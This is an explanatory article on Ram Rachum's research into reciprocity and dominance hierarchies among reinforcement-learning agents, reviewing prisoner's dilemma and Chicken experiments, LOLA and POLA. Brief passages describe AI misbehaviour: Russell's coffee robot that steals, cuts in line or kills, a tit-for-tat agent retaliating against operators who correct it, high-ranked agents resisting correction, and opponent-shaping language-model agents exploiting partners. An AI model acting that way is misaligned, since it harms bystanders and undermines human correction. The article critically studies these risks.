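# Ram Rachum's research on emergent reciprocity among reinforcement learning agents

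## What is reciprocity, and why does Ram Rachum want AI agents to learn it?

Ram Rachum is an AI safety researcher who tries to get artificial agents to develop social behaviour, above all reciprocity, which means cooperating with those who cooperate and retaliating against those who don't. *Using machine learning to understand our society*, Rachum's slide deck from about 2022, lists twelve years as a software developer (most recently at Google), hobby-scale experiments from 2009, and full-time research from March 2022. *Research update* (Rachum, 2025) describes three years of working alone before an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at the University of California, Berkeley. Rachum is also an affiliate of Reuth Mirsky's lab at Tufts University.

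The work appears in a handful of papers and in monthly emails to a mailing list. The papers deserve more trust because they state their methods. The emails often show a single training run and sometimes omit the rules of the game or the algorithm because a paper might follow.

### Reward, and a game about cooperation

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns from rewards rather than from being shown correct answers. At each step, the agent observes its situation, and its policy, usually a neural network, gives a probability to each possible action. The agent takes one action and receives a number, the reward. After many steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that earned more than expected become more likely. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, so an action that worked earlier may stop working as the other agents change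 their behavior.

The usual test bed for cooperation among such agents is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In *Experiment for showing how reciprocity can be taught*, a short program from 2022, Rachum used these rewards for the learning agent:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1 | −3 |
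| **Agent defects** | 0 | −2 |

An agent scores one point more by defecting, whatever its partner does, so a selfish player should defect in a single round. But cooperating lowers the agent's own score by one point and raises its partner's by two, so two cooperators lose 1 each per round while two defectors lose 2 each. When the game is repeated, defecting may no longer be the best choice, because the partner can respond in later rounds.

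The simplest way to respond is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy whatever the partner did last. Against a tit-for-tat player, ten rounds of defection earn 0 once and −2 nine times, for a total of −18. Ten rounds of cooperation earn −10. (The best possible score is −9, from cooperating nine times and defecting on the last move, when no round remains in which the partner could retaliate.)

An RL agent can learn to cooperate by trial and error if its partner always plays tit-for-tat, but two agents that both start from scratch usually can't. At first, neither agent's moves depend on the other's, so defecting earns an extra point each round and both drift into it. On one slide, Rachum complained that RL agents "just don't get" tit-for-tat.

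### How good is tit-for-tat?

Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran two computer tournaments in which submitted strategies played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat won both. Axelrod drew general lessons about successful play from the results, and these spread through biology, economics and political science.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) checked the tournament's results by rerunning the original Fortran code of its entries. Only a report survives from the first tournament. In the rerun, tit-for-tat came first again, and the rankings mostly held apart from one strategy that did unexpectedly badly. The successful entries tended to cooperate, respond to defection and forgive.

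They then ran a much larger tournament, drawing on a library of more than 250 strategies. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best of Axelrod's original entries finished only 16th. Almost all of the fifteen strategies above it had learned to play through RL techniques. But when they added only one to four new strategies to the original field, tit-for-tat still won a large proportion of the tournaments. Their explanation is that Axelrod's field happened to suit tit-for-tat.

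How well a reciprocator does depends on who else is playing, so "reciprocity wins" is too strong. The success of the RL-trained strategies doesn't contradict Rachum's complaint, since learning to beat a field of fixed opponents is much easier than learning alongside agents that are also changing. Whatever its rank, tit-for-tat matters for Rachum's purposes as the smallest working example of reciprocity.

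### Putting a number on reciprocity

A simple way to measure reciprocity is to compare how an agent treats a partner who has just cooperated with how it treats one who has just defected:

*r* = P(cooperate | partner cooperated) − P(cooperate | partner defected)

Tit-for-tat scores 1 − 0 = 1. An agent that always cooperates scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always defects scores 0 − 0 = 0. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 60% of the time after defection scores only 0.3, even though it cooperates on most moves. So a high cooperation rate (the share of moves on which an agent cooperates) isn't evidence of reciprocity by itself.

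That formula is an illustration. Rachum's own appears in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper about explaining what RL agents have learned. His formula averages the probability that the agent repeats its partner's last move over a chosen set of situations. If the partner has just cooperated in half of the situations and defected in the other half, the result equals (1 + *r*)/2. Tit-for-tat then scores 1, while always cooperating and always defecting each score 0.5.

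The score depends heavily on the choice of situations. If 90% of them follow cooperation, an agent that always cooperates scores 0.9 and looks nearly as reciprocal as tit-for-tat, even though it ignores its partner. The difference *r* doesn't have this problem. Rachum and colleagues include the same kind of subtraction elsewhere in the paper, as a general method for measuring how much more likely an action is in one situation than in another.

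The formula also came late. In the *Research update* of October 2024, two and a half years into the full-time work, Rachum could define particular social behaviours but had only a vague intuition for the broader phenomenon the research was meant to find. Rachum judged a plot of three agents' rewards promising partly because it was reminiscent of cats fighting. This is normal in exploratory research, but it means that claims of "more reciprocal" agents in updates from that period should be checked against what Rachum measured.

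Both formulas assume a game in which every move is labelled "cooperate" or "defect", but most real-life situations don't have such labels. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out that tit-for-tat doesn't carry over directly to settings where cooperating takes many steps spread over time and space. They wrote a learning algorithm that reciprocates in such settings, and found that it could lead selfish learners towards better outcomes for the group in two-player and five-player games. Rachum instead wants agents that start out selfish and learn to reciprocate without anyone building reciprocity in.

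### What Rachum was looking for in 2021

The clearest early statement of that aim is a message to an RL mailing list, *Research into social behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma?* (Rachum, 2021). Rachum asked whether anyone had studied RL agents that develop social behaviour in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Rachum wrote that tit-for-tat rewards and punishes one individual at a time, and wanted to see an entire group learn to reward and punish other players according to how they had behaved towards the group. A decade earlier, Rachum had programmed such a scenario by hand, without learning agents.

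Members of the list suggested two papers.

One was Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. Baker, then at OpenAI, changed the rewards during training. In each episode a random draw divides the agents into groups, and members of a group receive a share of each other's rewards, with random weights. No agent sees these weights exactly. Each gets a noisy version, and the amount of noise differs from agent to agent. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner is friend or foe has to watch what the partner does and react, and Baker's bet was that this would teach reciprocity. For the test Baker removed the sharing and the noise, leaving the ordinary selfish game. (The payoffs were those in the table above, doubled and shifted up by four points, so strategically it is the same game.)

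In ten independent runs, agents trained on purely selfish rewards ended in mutual defection, while agents trained with the random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves. The latter also defected more against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates. The uncertainty mattered, since reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and knew it for certain. In a three-player version, agents also tended to match the past conduct of a player they had only watched, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. They tracked reputations less consistently over longer periods.

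Rachum skimmed the paper and called it a step in the right direction with too many moving parts. Baker "does gently coerce the agents into teams", and the complexity made it hard to see "the simplest essence of cooperation". Rachum wanted teams to form with fewer "training wheels". The objection is partly fair. Baker's agents reciprocate after the shared rewards are gone, so their behaviour isn't just a response to those rewards. But the training did give them teams, which won't satisfy anyone asking where teams come from.

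Mirco Musolesi suggested the other paper, *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which he wrote with Nicolas Anastassacos and Stephen Hailes. In it, selfish agents see how others have behaved and choose whom to play with. A known defector has trouble finding a good partner, so even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate. The agents learned to retaliate against defectors and cooperate with the rest. Rachum read this one to the end, called it great, and expected to borrow some version of the partner selection. But the cooperation was still between the two players in each game, and no agents punished or rewarded others as a group.

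In later slides, Rachum wrote that no researcher had managed to get selfish agents to cooperate. Rachum put an asterisk on the claim and described the talk as oversimplified, but had already read and praised a counterexample, the partner-selection paper. The remaining problem was the narrower one described in the mailing-list message: how to get reciprocity by groups with as little scaffolding as possible.

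### Why this might make AI safer

On the front page of the research site, Rachum proposes to make AI safe by getting agents to cooperate, reciprocate and work in teams, using lessons from animal and human societies. It isn't obvious why better social behaviour should lead to safety. The fullest argument for this is in Rachum (2024), *Can AI agents learn to be good?*, a blog post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology.

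Rachum's argument starts with a scenario adapted from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A robot learns by trial and error to fetch coffee, and it earns more reward for being fast and cheap. Even though nobody gave it bad intentions, it could learn to pay with a stolen card number, cut in line or, with the right hardware, kill the other customers, because these methods work.

Rachum doubts that the obvious fix, a list of prohibitions, would work, for two reasons. Users kept finding ways around ChatGPT's rules as OpenAI tightened them. Any set of moral rules also seems to run into dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, where following one rule means breaking another. Rachum suggests that something like Gödel's incompleteness theorem might hold for moral rules, but this is a guess, and his argument doesn't require it. People form much of their sense of right and wrong by dealing with other people,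 and only afterwards turn it into rules. If agents went through a similar social process, they might come to understand goodness in a way that doesn't depend on rules.

Rachum says only "might", and writes in the post, "This line of research is not being applied to AI Safety yet." The agents would first need social behaviour much closer to the human level, including an understanding of right and wrong. Someone would then have to train them on real tasks and get them to apply that understanding in ways that fit human values.

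Rachum also gives another reason why groups of agents could make AI safer. In *Ram Rachum*, a profile page on the Future of Life Institute's site, Rachum writes that the goals are interpretability (people can understand why a system acts as it does) and corrigibility (people can correct it). Rachum believes a group of agents could provide both, much as a human team is easier to see into than one person working alone. The comparison has some merit, because colleagues have to tell each other things and a manager can listen in. But this helps only if the manager can follow the conversation, and learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee that agents will signal to each other in a form people can read.

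Rachum submitted this version to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation problems involving AI, as a proposal called *Opponent Shaping for AI Interpretability and Corrigibility*. (Opponent shaping is a family of learning methods in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what others learn.) The foundation rejected it. Rachum (2024) quotes the reply from that spring in *Research update*. The reviewers appreciated the application but saw it as using multi-agent methods "to solve an (important) single-alignment problem", which wasn't the foundation's mission. Rachum told the mailing list that the rejection hurt but was fair.

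The reviewers were judging whether the idea was in scope, so their answer isn't evidence that it would fail. But they had noticed a real difference in aims. Rachum wants cooperation between agents as a means to a good relationship between AI and people, while the foundation is more interested in the cooperation itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes arrangements that make cooperation stable "without having to rewrite the agents' underlying preferences", whereas Rachum hopes the agents themselves will change.

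The most speculative version of the argument appears in *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment*, a three-part sequence that Rachum wrote with the researcher David Manheim on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. They hold that conflict between human values is permanent and worth keeping, and that an AI that resolved it by reducing those values to one objective would destroy much of what people care about. They draw on agonistic democracy, a school of political thought in which democracies work because of the struggle between parties. Rachum's solo post includes none of this, and its argument doesn't need it or gain much from it.

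The last part of the sequence, Rachum and Manheim's *12 Angry Agents, or: A Plan for AI Empathy*, turns to mechanisms. It is named after the 1957 jury-room film. In their reading, the jurors come to understand the accused because they live through conflicts resembling his. To give agents a similar experience, Rachum and Manheim want a stand-in for pain, and they propose that pain's key property is that it worsens performance. When an agent's reward fell below a threshold, the system would inject noise into its neural network, adding more noise the lower the reward, and the agent would start making mistakes. A second agent that trained alongside it for long enough would learn to take this into account. If the two shared a goal, the second agent would have a reason to keep the first out of pain.

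A reader objected that if pain only made animals perform worse, evolution should have removed it. The reply in the comments was that pain probably did begin as protection for the individual, but that societies have since grown up around it. The authors call the model "a wild, wild guess", and the parts they list as missing make up most of the plan. These include the rules of the environment, the step from pain to empathy, and the step from empathy to real tasks.

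### From agents to people

If agents do learn to reciprocate with each other, would they be safe for people? That is, would the habit carry over to someone who can't reward them or retaliate?

The payoffs give a reason to worry, because a selfish learner that can recognise partners who always cooperate will learn to exploit them. It cooperates with tit-for-tat because each defection gains one point now but loses two in the next round. Against a partner who cooperates no matter what, defection brings the gain without the later loss. Over ten rounds, the learner earns 0 points by defecting and −10 by cooperating.

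People will often be in that position. They may not notice the harm, may deal with the system only once, or may have nothing it needs. For example, reciprocity gives the coffee robot no reason to spare the customers in the queue, because they will probably never see it again and can't retaliate if it kills them.

Commenters on the LessWrong sequence raised a related objection. They argued that people tolerate deep disagreements partly because they depend on one another, whereas a sufficiently powerful AI wouldn't depend on anyone. The authors replied that the opening post set out a direction and didn't claim to show that it was achievable. That is reasonable for a forum post, but it doesn't answer the objection.

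In Rachum's defence, habits can outlive the incentives that produced them. Baker's agents defected less against a program that always cooperates than against one that always defects, although neither program would have changed its behaviour in response. But those agents couldn't know at the start that their partner was harmless, and a capable AI dealing with an ordinary person often would know.

Reputation could also help, because bystanders can punish an AI when its victim can't. Chiva Gil is adapting this kind of indirect reciprocity to populations of learning agents in a doctoral project at the University of Amsterdam, and names large and diverse populations as an unsolved challenge for the field. Indirect reciprocity also requires witnesses whose good opinion is useful to the AI.

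The best reply is that Rachum sees reciprocity as a step towards agents that understand right and wrong, and such agents would spare the customers whether or not anyone could retaliate. But this depends on agents moving from trading favours to caring about others, and the only mechanism proposed for that step also fails to protect victims who can't retaliate. Rachum and Manheim write that when two of their agents compete for a resource, one may learn to cause the other pain, until the victim retaliates and makes it stop.

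Retaliation can also conflict with corrigibility, an agent's acceptance of correction. A tit-for-tat agent answers harm with harm, and it may be unable to distinguish an operator who interrupts it or cuts its reward from a partner who has defected. The analogy with transparent human teams doesn't address this problem.

Rachum (2025), in *Research update*, describes team formation as agents splitting into groups that cooperate internally and defect against outsiders. Agents could fit that description while treating every human as an outsider, so an experiment that produced teams would still have to test whether the agents include humans in them.

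## What do agents learn when each one learns on its own?

The simplest case has only one learner. In *Experiment for showing how reciprocity can be taught*, the short script whose rewards appear in the table above, an agent plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a hardcoded tit-for-tat partner. The agent sees the round number and the partner's last move. Before training, it averaged −14.05 over 1,000 games. After 3,000 training steps, or about 300 games, it averaged −12.24, and it cooperated in all ten rounds of a sample game.

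Against tit-for-tat, cooperating costs 1 point now and brings 2 in the next round, so each cooperation gains 1 point overall, except in the last round, where it just loses 1. If the agent cooperates with the same probability *p* in every round, its expected score is

−18 + 8*p*

An agent that chose by coin flip would score −14, halfway between the scores for constant defection and constant cooperation. The untrained agent therefore did about as well as one choosing at random. The score of −12.24 corresponds to cooperating 72% of the time.

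The sample game looks better than that because the script prints the agent's most likely move in each round but calculates the average from moves drawn at random according to the agent's probabilities. If an agent cooperated with probability 72% in every situation, the script would print ten cooperations. The agent also hadn't learned to defect in the last round, although it could see the round number.

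Only the partner is shown to reciprocate. In the sample game, the agent cooperates but never faces a defection it could respond to. Longer training wouldn't have taught it to reciprocate. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is the better choice in each of the first nine rounds whether the partner has just cooperated or just defected, so an agent that learned the best policy would ignore the partner's last move instead of copying it as tit-for-tat does.

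Rachum told the mailing list about the script, "This result isn't innovative, but it was fun to program." The next step, according to comments in the code, is to get agents to learn reciprocity without a hardcoded partner.

### When the partner learns too

An agent can also play against a second learner instead of tit-for-tat. The two are independent learners if each improves its own reward without modelling how its behaviour changes what the other learns.

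Cooperation is hard for the agents in a ten-round game. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so two selfish players should both defect in it. Since nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* notes that consistent defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is fixed, while games between players who expect to keep meeting have many equilibria, some of them fully cooperative.

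Learning algorithms have usually ended up defecting. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) lists studies going back to 1996 in which pairs of learning players often finished in mutual defection, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same outcome for independently trained agents. But in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), differences in how fast selfish learners learn can determine whether a population ends in unconditional defection or in stable, nearly optimal cooperation.

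Independent learners do much better when their interests don't conflict. In October 2022, Rachum described a game called musical chairs, in which five agents each pick one of five chairs. An agent alone on a chair gets 1 point, and agents who pick the same chair split the point. They can't communicate or see where anyone else is sitting. Their average score started at 336, which is what random seating would earn over 500 rounds, and reached the maximum of 500. One agent leaned towards chair 2 for a while before settling on chair 1. Once an agent commits to a chair, every other agent earns more by going elsewhere, so the seating is stable.

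### Chicken

Musical chairs has no bad seats. Chicken, a standard game that Rachum turned to a few months later, keeps the self-reinforcing conventions but makes them unequal. Each player chooses hawk (escalate) or dove (yield). These are one agent's rewards in the version that Rachum later published:

| | Partner plays dove | Partner plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays dove** | 0 | −2 |
| **Agent plays hawk** | 5 | −10 |

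In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the partner does. In Chicken, the best move is the opposite of the partner's. If the partner plays hawk with probability *q*, hawk earns 5 − 15*q* on average and dove earns −2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 5/13, or about 38%. If one agent plays hawk more often than that and the other plays it less often, the first agent's best response is hawk and the second's is dove, which widens the gap between their hawk rates.

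When Rachum trained two otherwise identical agents on repeated Chicken in early 2023, one learned always to play hawk and the other always to play dove. This convention works because it avoids the disastrous clash of two hawks, but it's bad for the dove. The dove can't improve its position by switching to hawk, since with the rewards above that would turn its −2 into −10.

Rachum then put six numbered agents together and let each see its opponent's number. They usually adopted one of two rules, "the higher number plays hawk" or the reverse, so a meaningless label determined which agents earned more. That April, Rachum reported that other researchers had correctly guessed why. The number entered the neural network as a single quantity, which made "yield to high numbers" an easy rule to learn. When Rachum gave each opponent a separate input instead, the agents took longer to settle and their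 ranks no longer followed their numbers. The order also contained a cycle in which agent 5 dominated agent 4, agent 4 dominated agent 2, and agent 2 dominated agent 5. Rachum's update includes only one run of that variant, so the cycle could have been an accident.

### Three hundred pecking orders

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) ran the full experiment in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their game, Chicken Coop, divides six agents into three random pairs in each episode, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. An agent observes only its opponent's identity. Each agent has its own neural network, trained on that agent's reward alone with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The networks update after every 512 episodes. Agents play only against members of their own population.

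The measurements are simple. An agent's aggressiveness is the share of rounds in which it plays hawk. For two agents *i* and *j*, the paper defines

rapport = |*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ|

where *g* is each agent's aggressiveness towards the other. (The name is confusing, because high rapport means a lopsided relationship.) If rapport exceeds 0.55, the pair has a dominance relationship, and the more aggressive agent is the dominant one. A pair with hawk rates of 90% and 10% qualifies, with a rapport of 0.8. A pair at 70% and 30% doesn't. The dominance hierarchy is the full list of who dominates whom.

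In the conference version, Rachum and colleagues state that all 300 populations converged to a hierarchy. An agent that dominates three of its five opponents plays hawk in about three fifths of its rounds, so the agents' aggressiveness levels settle at roughly even steps between 0 and 1.

Six agents form 15 pairs, and either member of a pair could be dominant, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 720 of these, about 2%, are free of cycles. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle. If a separate coin toss had decided which agent was dominant in each pair, nearly all of the hierarchies would have contained a cycle.

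Which agent ended up on top looks like chance. If every population had drawn one of the 720 cycle-free orders at random, 300 draws would give about 245 different orders on average, close to the actual 248. The link between an agent's rank and its number in the early runs seems to have disappeared.

So the pairs aren't independent, even though no agent watches the others' games. Rachum and colleagues don't test why. A likely reason is that each agent uses one network against all five opponents. Winning with hawk against one opponent probably makes the network somewhat more hawkish towards the rest, and losing makes it more dovish, which would tend to sort the agents along a single scale. Comparing different ways of feeding the opponent's identity to the network would be a good test of this, given what happened in April 2023, but the paper doesn't include one.

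Rachum and colleagues did test the effect of noise in identity, by having the environment replace the opponent's number with a random one at a set probability. They tried eleven levels of accuracy, from none to perfect, with ten populations at each, and found that rapport rose as agents identified their opponents more accurately. The gradual change between the two extremes is the informative part, because the definitions already guarantee that no full hierarchy can form at zero accuracy. An agent that can't tell its opponents apart has the same hawk rate against all of them, and three rates between 0 and 1 can't all differ from each other by more than 0.55.

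People show something similar. In the laboratory experiment in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, players matched within one population converged closely on mixed play, with everyone playing hawk some of the time. When the experimenters split the same players into two populations and matched across them, play moved towards one population playing hawk and the other dove. Players can only form a convention like this if there is some difference between them to base it on.

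### How much like chickens?

Rachum called the pattern a "pecking order" in February 2023 and a "social order" in April. He began using the term "dominance hierarchy" in May, after reading about the subject and consulting other researchers. Strauss, Curley and colleagues trace it to Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe's work a century ago on the "pecking order" in chickens.

The 2024 paper compares its agents with 14 groups of four hens and 20 groups of twelve male mice. Among both the hens and the agents, hierarchies differ from group to group, and members mostly keep their positions. The graph of average aggressiveness by rank adds little, because it includes only the agent populations without dominance cycles. In those populations, the top agent dominates five others, the next dominates four, and so on, so this ordering necessarily produces the graph's even steps.

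To compare their agents with mice, Rachum and colleagues trained 30 populations of twelve agents. Among both the agents and the mice, cycles were least common at the top and bottom ranks. This is weak evidence that the agents and the mice work alike, partly because the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the greatest similarity to the mice. Many different mechanisms could also produce this pattern, because an agent in the middle has close neighbours on both sides with whom it could form a cycle, while one at the top or bottom has them on only one side.

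Rachum and his coauthors credit Olof Leimar's 2021 model with earlier, similar results on dominance among learning agents, but that model used genetic algorithms as well as RL and aimed to reproduce animal behaviour faithfully. They show that dominance needs only a two-move game, a number identifying the opponent and an off-the-shelf algorithm. The public code, *Chicken Coop*, includes commands for the main run and for the noise, newcomer and twelve-agent experiments, which makes the work easy to check.

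### Enforcing the order and passing it on

Once a hierarchy has formed, every agent above the bottom helps maintain it. A dominant agent routinely plays hawk against its subordinates, so a subordinate that tries hawk usually gets −10. Rachum and colleagues call this enforcement and compare it to a punishment or sanction.

They then tested whether experienced agents could pass the hierarchy on. From each of ten trained populations, they repeatedly picked zero to four agents at random and added untrained newcomers to make a new group of six. After training the newcomers, they checked whether the one that came to dominate in each pair of newcomers had taken the place of the agent that dominated the corresponding pair in the original population. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median agreement was 80%, or roughly five of the six newcomer pairs.

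An experienced agent can indirectly teach two newcomers which of them should yield to the other, even though its network stores only how to treat its own opponents. If it always plays hawk against one newcomer and dove against the other, the first learns to yield and the second learns to play hawk, and they may keep those habits when they meet each other.

The experienced agents may be passing on a rough sense of high and low, with the rest left to chance. That would be enough to explain the result. Suppose two newcomers always sort themselves correctly if an experienced agent ranked between them in the old order, and sort themselves at random otherwise. If the two experienced agents are chosen at random and the order has no cycles, half of the newcomer pairs will have an experienced agent between them on average. The mean agreement would then be 75%, with a median of five pairs in six.

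Rachum and colleagues suggest repeating the process indefinitely, with each generation of newcomers teaching the next, until the hierarchy no longer depends on any particular agents. They report only one handover. If each handover preserved 80% of the relationships and errors were independent, 68% would match the original after two handovers and 61% after three, and the share would keep falling toward the 50% expected by chance. As the paper describes the procedure, only the newcomers trained, so the experienced agents couldn't learn to give way to newcomers who kept challenging them. A population in which every agent keeps learning would be a harder test of enforcement.

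The paper has other limits, most of which it states. It uses one algorithm under one training regime. In preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for some time and then moved to another. High rank has no disadvantage in this game, and the agents have no shared task that would give them a reason to cooperate.

The paper ends with a hypothesis related to Rachum's safety aims: agents built on large foundation models and placed under similar social pressures might be more interpretable and corrigible, because human operators would recognise how they make decisions. None of the experiments test this. Later work on language models gives some reason to doubt that such agents would be more corrigible. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models were less susceptible than people to status cues unrelated to competence, but that a more capable model deferred less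 when told it held senior status, even to partners who might have had valuable information. An agent that has learned it ranks highest might also resist correction, though this evidence is indirect because the models were told their rank and didn't gain it through competition.

### Why a pecking order isn't reciprocity

Agents in Chicken Coop can't reciprocate, because each policy's only input is the opponent's identity and the episode ends after one round, so an agent can't respond to its opponent's move. Even enforcement by the dominant agent isn't retaliation, because that agent chooses hawk at the same moment as its challenger and would have done so whatever the challenger chose.

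Through training, an agent's past behaviour does affect how its opponents play. An agent that often plays hawk teaches its opponents to play dove, and one that often plays dove teaches them to play hawk. If yielding counts as cooperation, this is the opposite of reciprocity.

A longer record of past actions may matter more to agents than knowing whom they face. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) examined learners that could choose their partners. When they saw the opponent's identity and only a short record of past actions, mutual cooperation was not common. The paper's explanation is that a defector can profit by learning to exploit a single opponent, while a cooperator must learn to protect itself from many. With records of five or ten actions, the agents relied less on identity.

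*Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023) had already described a game in which agents see each other's moves. Two agents choose between two rewards of uncertain size, each with its own noisy estimates. Both receive the same reward if they agree, and both get nothing while they disagree. The longer a disagreement lasted, the more likely an agent was to give in, even when its own estimates favoured its original choice. In an earlier version, one agent's estimates were more accurate than the other's, and the researchers hoped the better-informed agent would signal this by holding out longer, but the behaviour never appeared. Responding to a partner's moves is a step towards reciprocity, but with identical rewards neither agent can gain at the other's expense. Rachum later told the mailing list that such fully cooperative games were less interesting, because the agents work as a "hivemind".

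In Chicken, the fair alternative to dominance is taking turns. A settled pair earns 5 and −2 per round, a total of 3. If the two agents alternated between hawk and dove, they would earn the same total, and each would average 1.5. To do this, they would need to remember who played hawk last or share some signal, such as the round number. Repeated play isn't enough by itself. In Rachum's first six-agent version, each pair played twenty rounds in a row and still settled into fixed roles.

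Memory wouldn't give the dominant agent a reason to share, either, since it would earn 3.5 fewer points per round by alternating. Each time the subordinate plays hawk against a hawk, it loses 8 points and the dominant agent loses 15, so a subordinate that kept playing hawk could make dominance a losing strategy and teach its partner to give way. But an independent learner responds to its own loss of 8 points without considering what its partner might learn from losing 15, so it goes back to playing dove.

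## Do agents reciprocate once they account for how others learn?

An agent that uses opponent shaping also considers what its partner will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an early and influential opponent-shaping method.

An independent learner adjusts its policy to do better against the policy its partner has now. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to do better against the policy its partner will have after one more learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ is the first agent's expected reward, the LOLA agent tries to increase

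V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step an independent learner would take in the partner's position. That step depends on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can influence it.

A simplified game shows why this favours reciprocity. Take the prisoner's dilemma rewards from Rachum's 2022 script, which are also the ones in the LOLA paper. Suppose the partner cooperates at random with probability *q*. The agent cooperates with probability *a* after its partner has cooperated and *b* after its partner has defected, so its reciprocity *r* is *a* − *b*. Each extra cooperation costs the partner 1 point and makes the agent more likely to cooperate in the next round by *r*, which is worth 2*r* points to the partner. Over a long game, the partner's gain from cooperating is therefore

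2*r* − 1

If *r* is above one half, the partner learns to cooperate more. If it's below one half, the partner learns to defect.

An independent learner drifts into defection here, lowering both *a* and *b*, because each cooperation costs it a point. A LOLA agent faces the same cost, but its update has an extra term. Raising *a* makes the partner's next step more cooperative, and so does lowering *b*. The extra term therefore pushes *a* up and *b* down, towards tit-for-tat. (If the partner learns very slowly, the term is small and the immediate cost of cooperating can outweigh it.)

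In 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 of mutual defection. They also reported that LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for independent learners. The 20.8% figure is misleading, because if a fifth of the independent pairs had kept up tit-for-tat cooperation, the average reward would have been about −1.8.

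When a LOLA agent played an independent learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than they would have under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gained more. LOLA's objective doesn't reward fairness. Later opponent-shaping agents have been more plainly exploitative. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, language-model agents trained to shape others exploited every type of opponent they met in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken.

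### Why Rachum chose POLA

In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) criticize LOLA for looking only a few learning steps ahead, assuming that the partner isn't a shaper itself, and needing access to the partner's learning algorithm. Their alternative, M-FOS, treats the partner's training as a "meta-game" in which each turn is a full episode. The shaper learns by trial and error which ways of playing change the partner's behavior to the shaper's benefit.

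Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA may update two networks very differently even when they behave identically, because it measures the size of a learning step by how far the network's weights move. Their method, POLA, instead penalises changes in the probabilities of actions, and assumes that the partner learns with the same kind of penalty. In its ideal form, agents that behave identically before an update also behave identically after it.

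That ideal form is usually too hard to compute, so in practice POLA approximates it with many simulated games per update. In ten runs using networks with memory of the whole game, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defects. LOLA agents often learned to always defect. POLA also produced reciprocity in the coin game, where two agents move around a 3×3 grid and can either take only coins of their own colour or take every coin at the other's expense.

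Rachum had planned to use M-FOS, but by May 2024 had decided that its meta-game was "a complex solution to a problem I don't have" and switched to POLA. POLA was also complex, and for about six months Rachum treated its objective function, which does the shaping, as a black box. The first two experiments below date from that period, which may be partly why Rachum found their results hard to explain.

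### Three agents and a love triangle

Rachum extended POLA to more than two agents and, in July 2024, described a run in which three of them played the prisoner's dilemma against each other simultaneously. Agents 1 and 2 both cooperated a lot with agent 0 but little with each other. A collaborator was puzzled that agent 0 earned the most even though it cooperated the most. Agent 0 earned more because it had two cooperative relationships, while each of the others had one cooperative relationship and one of mutual defection.

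Rachum called this a "love triangle". The agents initially differed only in their random starting values, so the pattern emerged during training. But it isn't team formation, because agent 0 would have to belong to two teams whose other members defect against each other. Rachum couldn't explain why agents 1 and 2 didn't start cooperating, which would have earned both of them more.

### Stable extortion

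In September 2024, Rachum replaced the neural networks with a much simpler learning model to make the experiments easier to debug. Two POLA agents then went through what Rachum describes as four phases. At first, defecting earned more reward than reciprocating, though the agents were discovering both. Then they became reciprocal enough that defecting was no longer worthwhile (in the simplified game above, this happens when *r* passes one half), and their cooperation rates rose sharply. Next, the agents learned to extort each other, and agent 1 did better. Finally, their cooperation rates settled at about 0.74 for agent 0 and 0.51 for agent 1.

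Extortion has a precise meaning here. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies. An extortionate one enforces

extorter's gain = χ × partner's gain

where both gains are measured from mutual defection and χ is greater than 1.

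For example, with the 2022 script's rewards, an extorter can enforce χ = 3 by cooperating with these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 0.5 |
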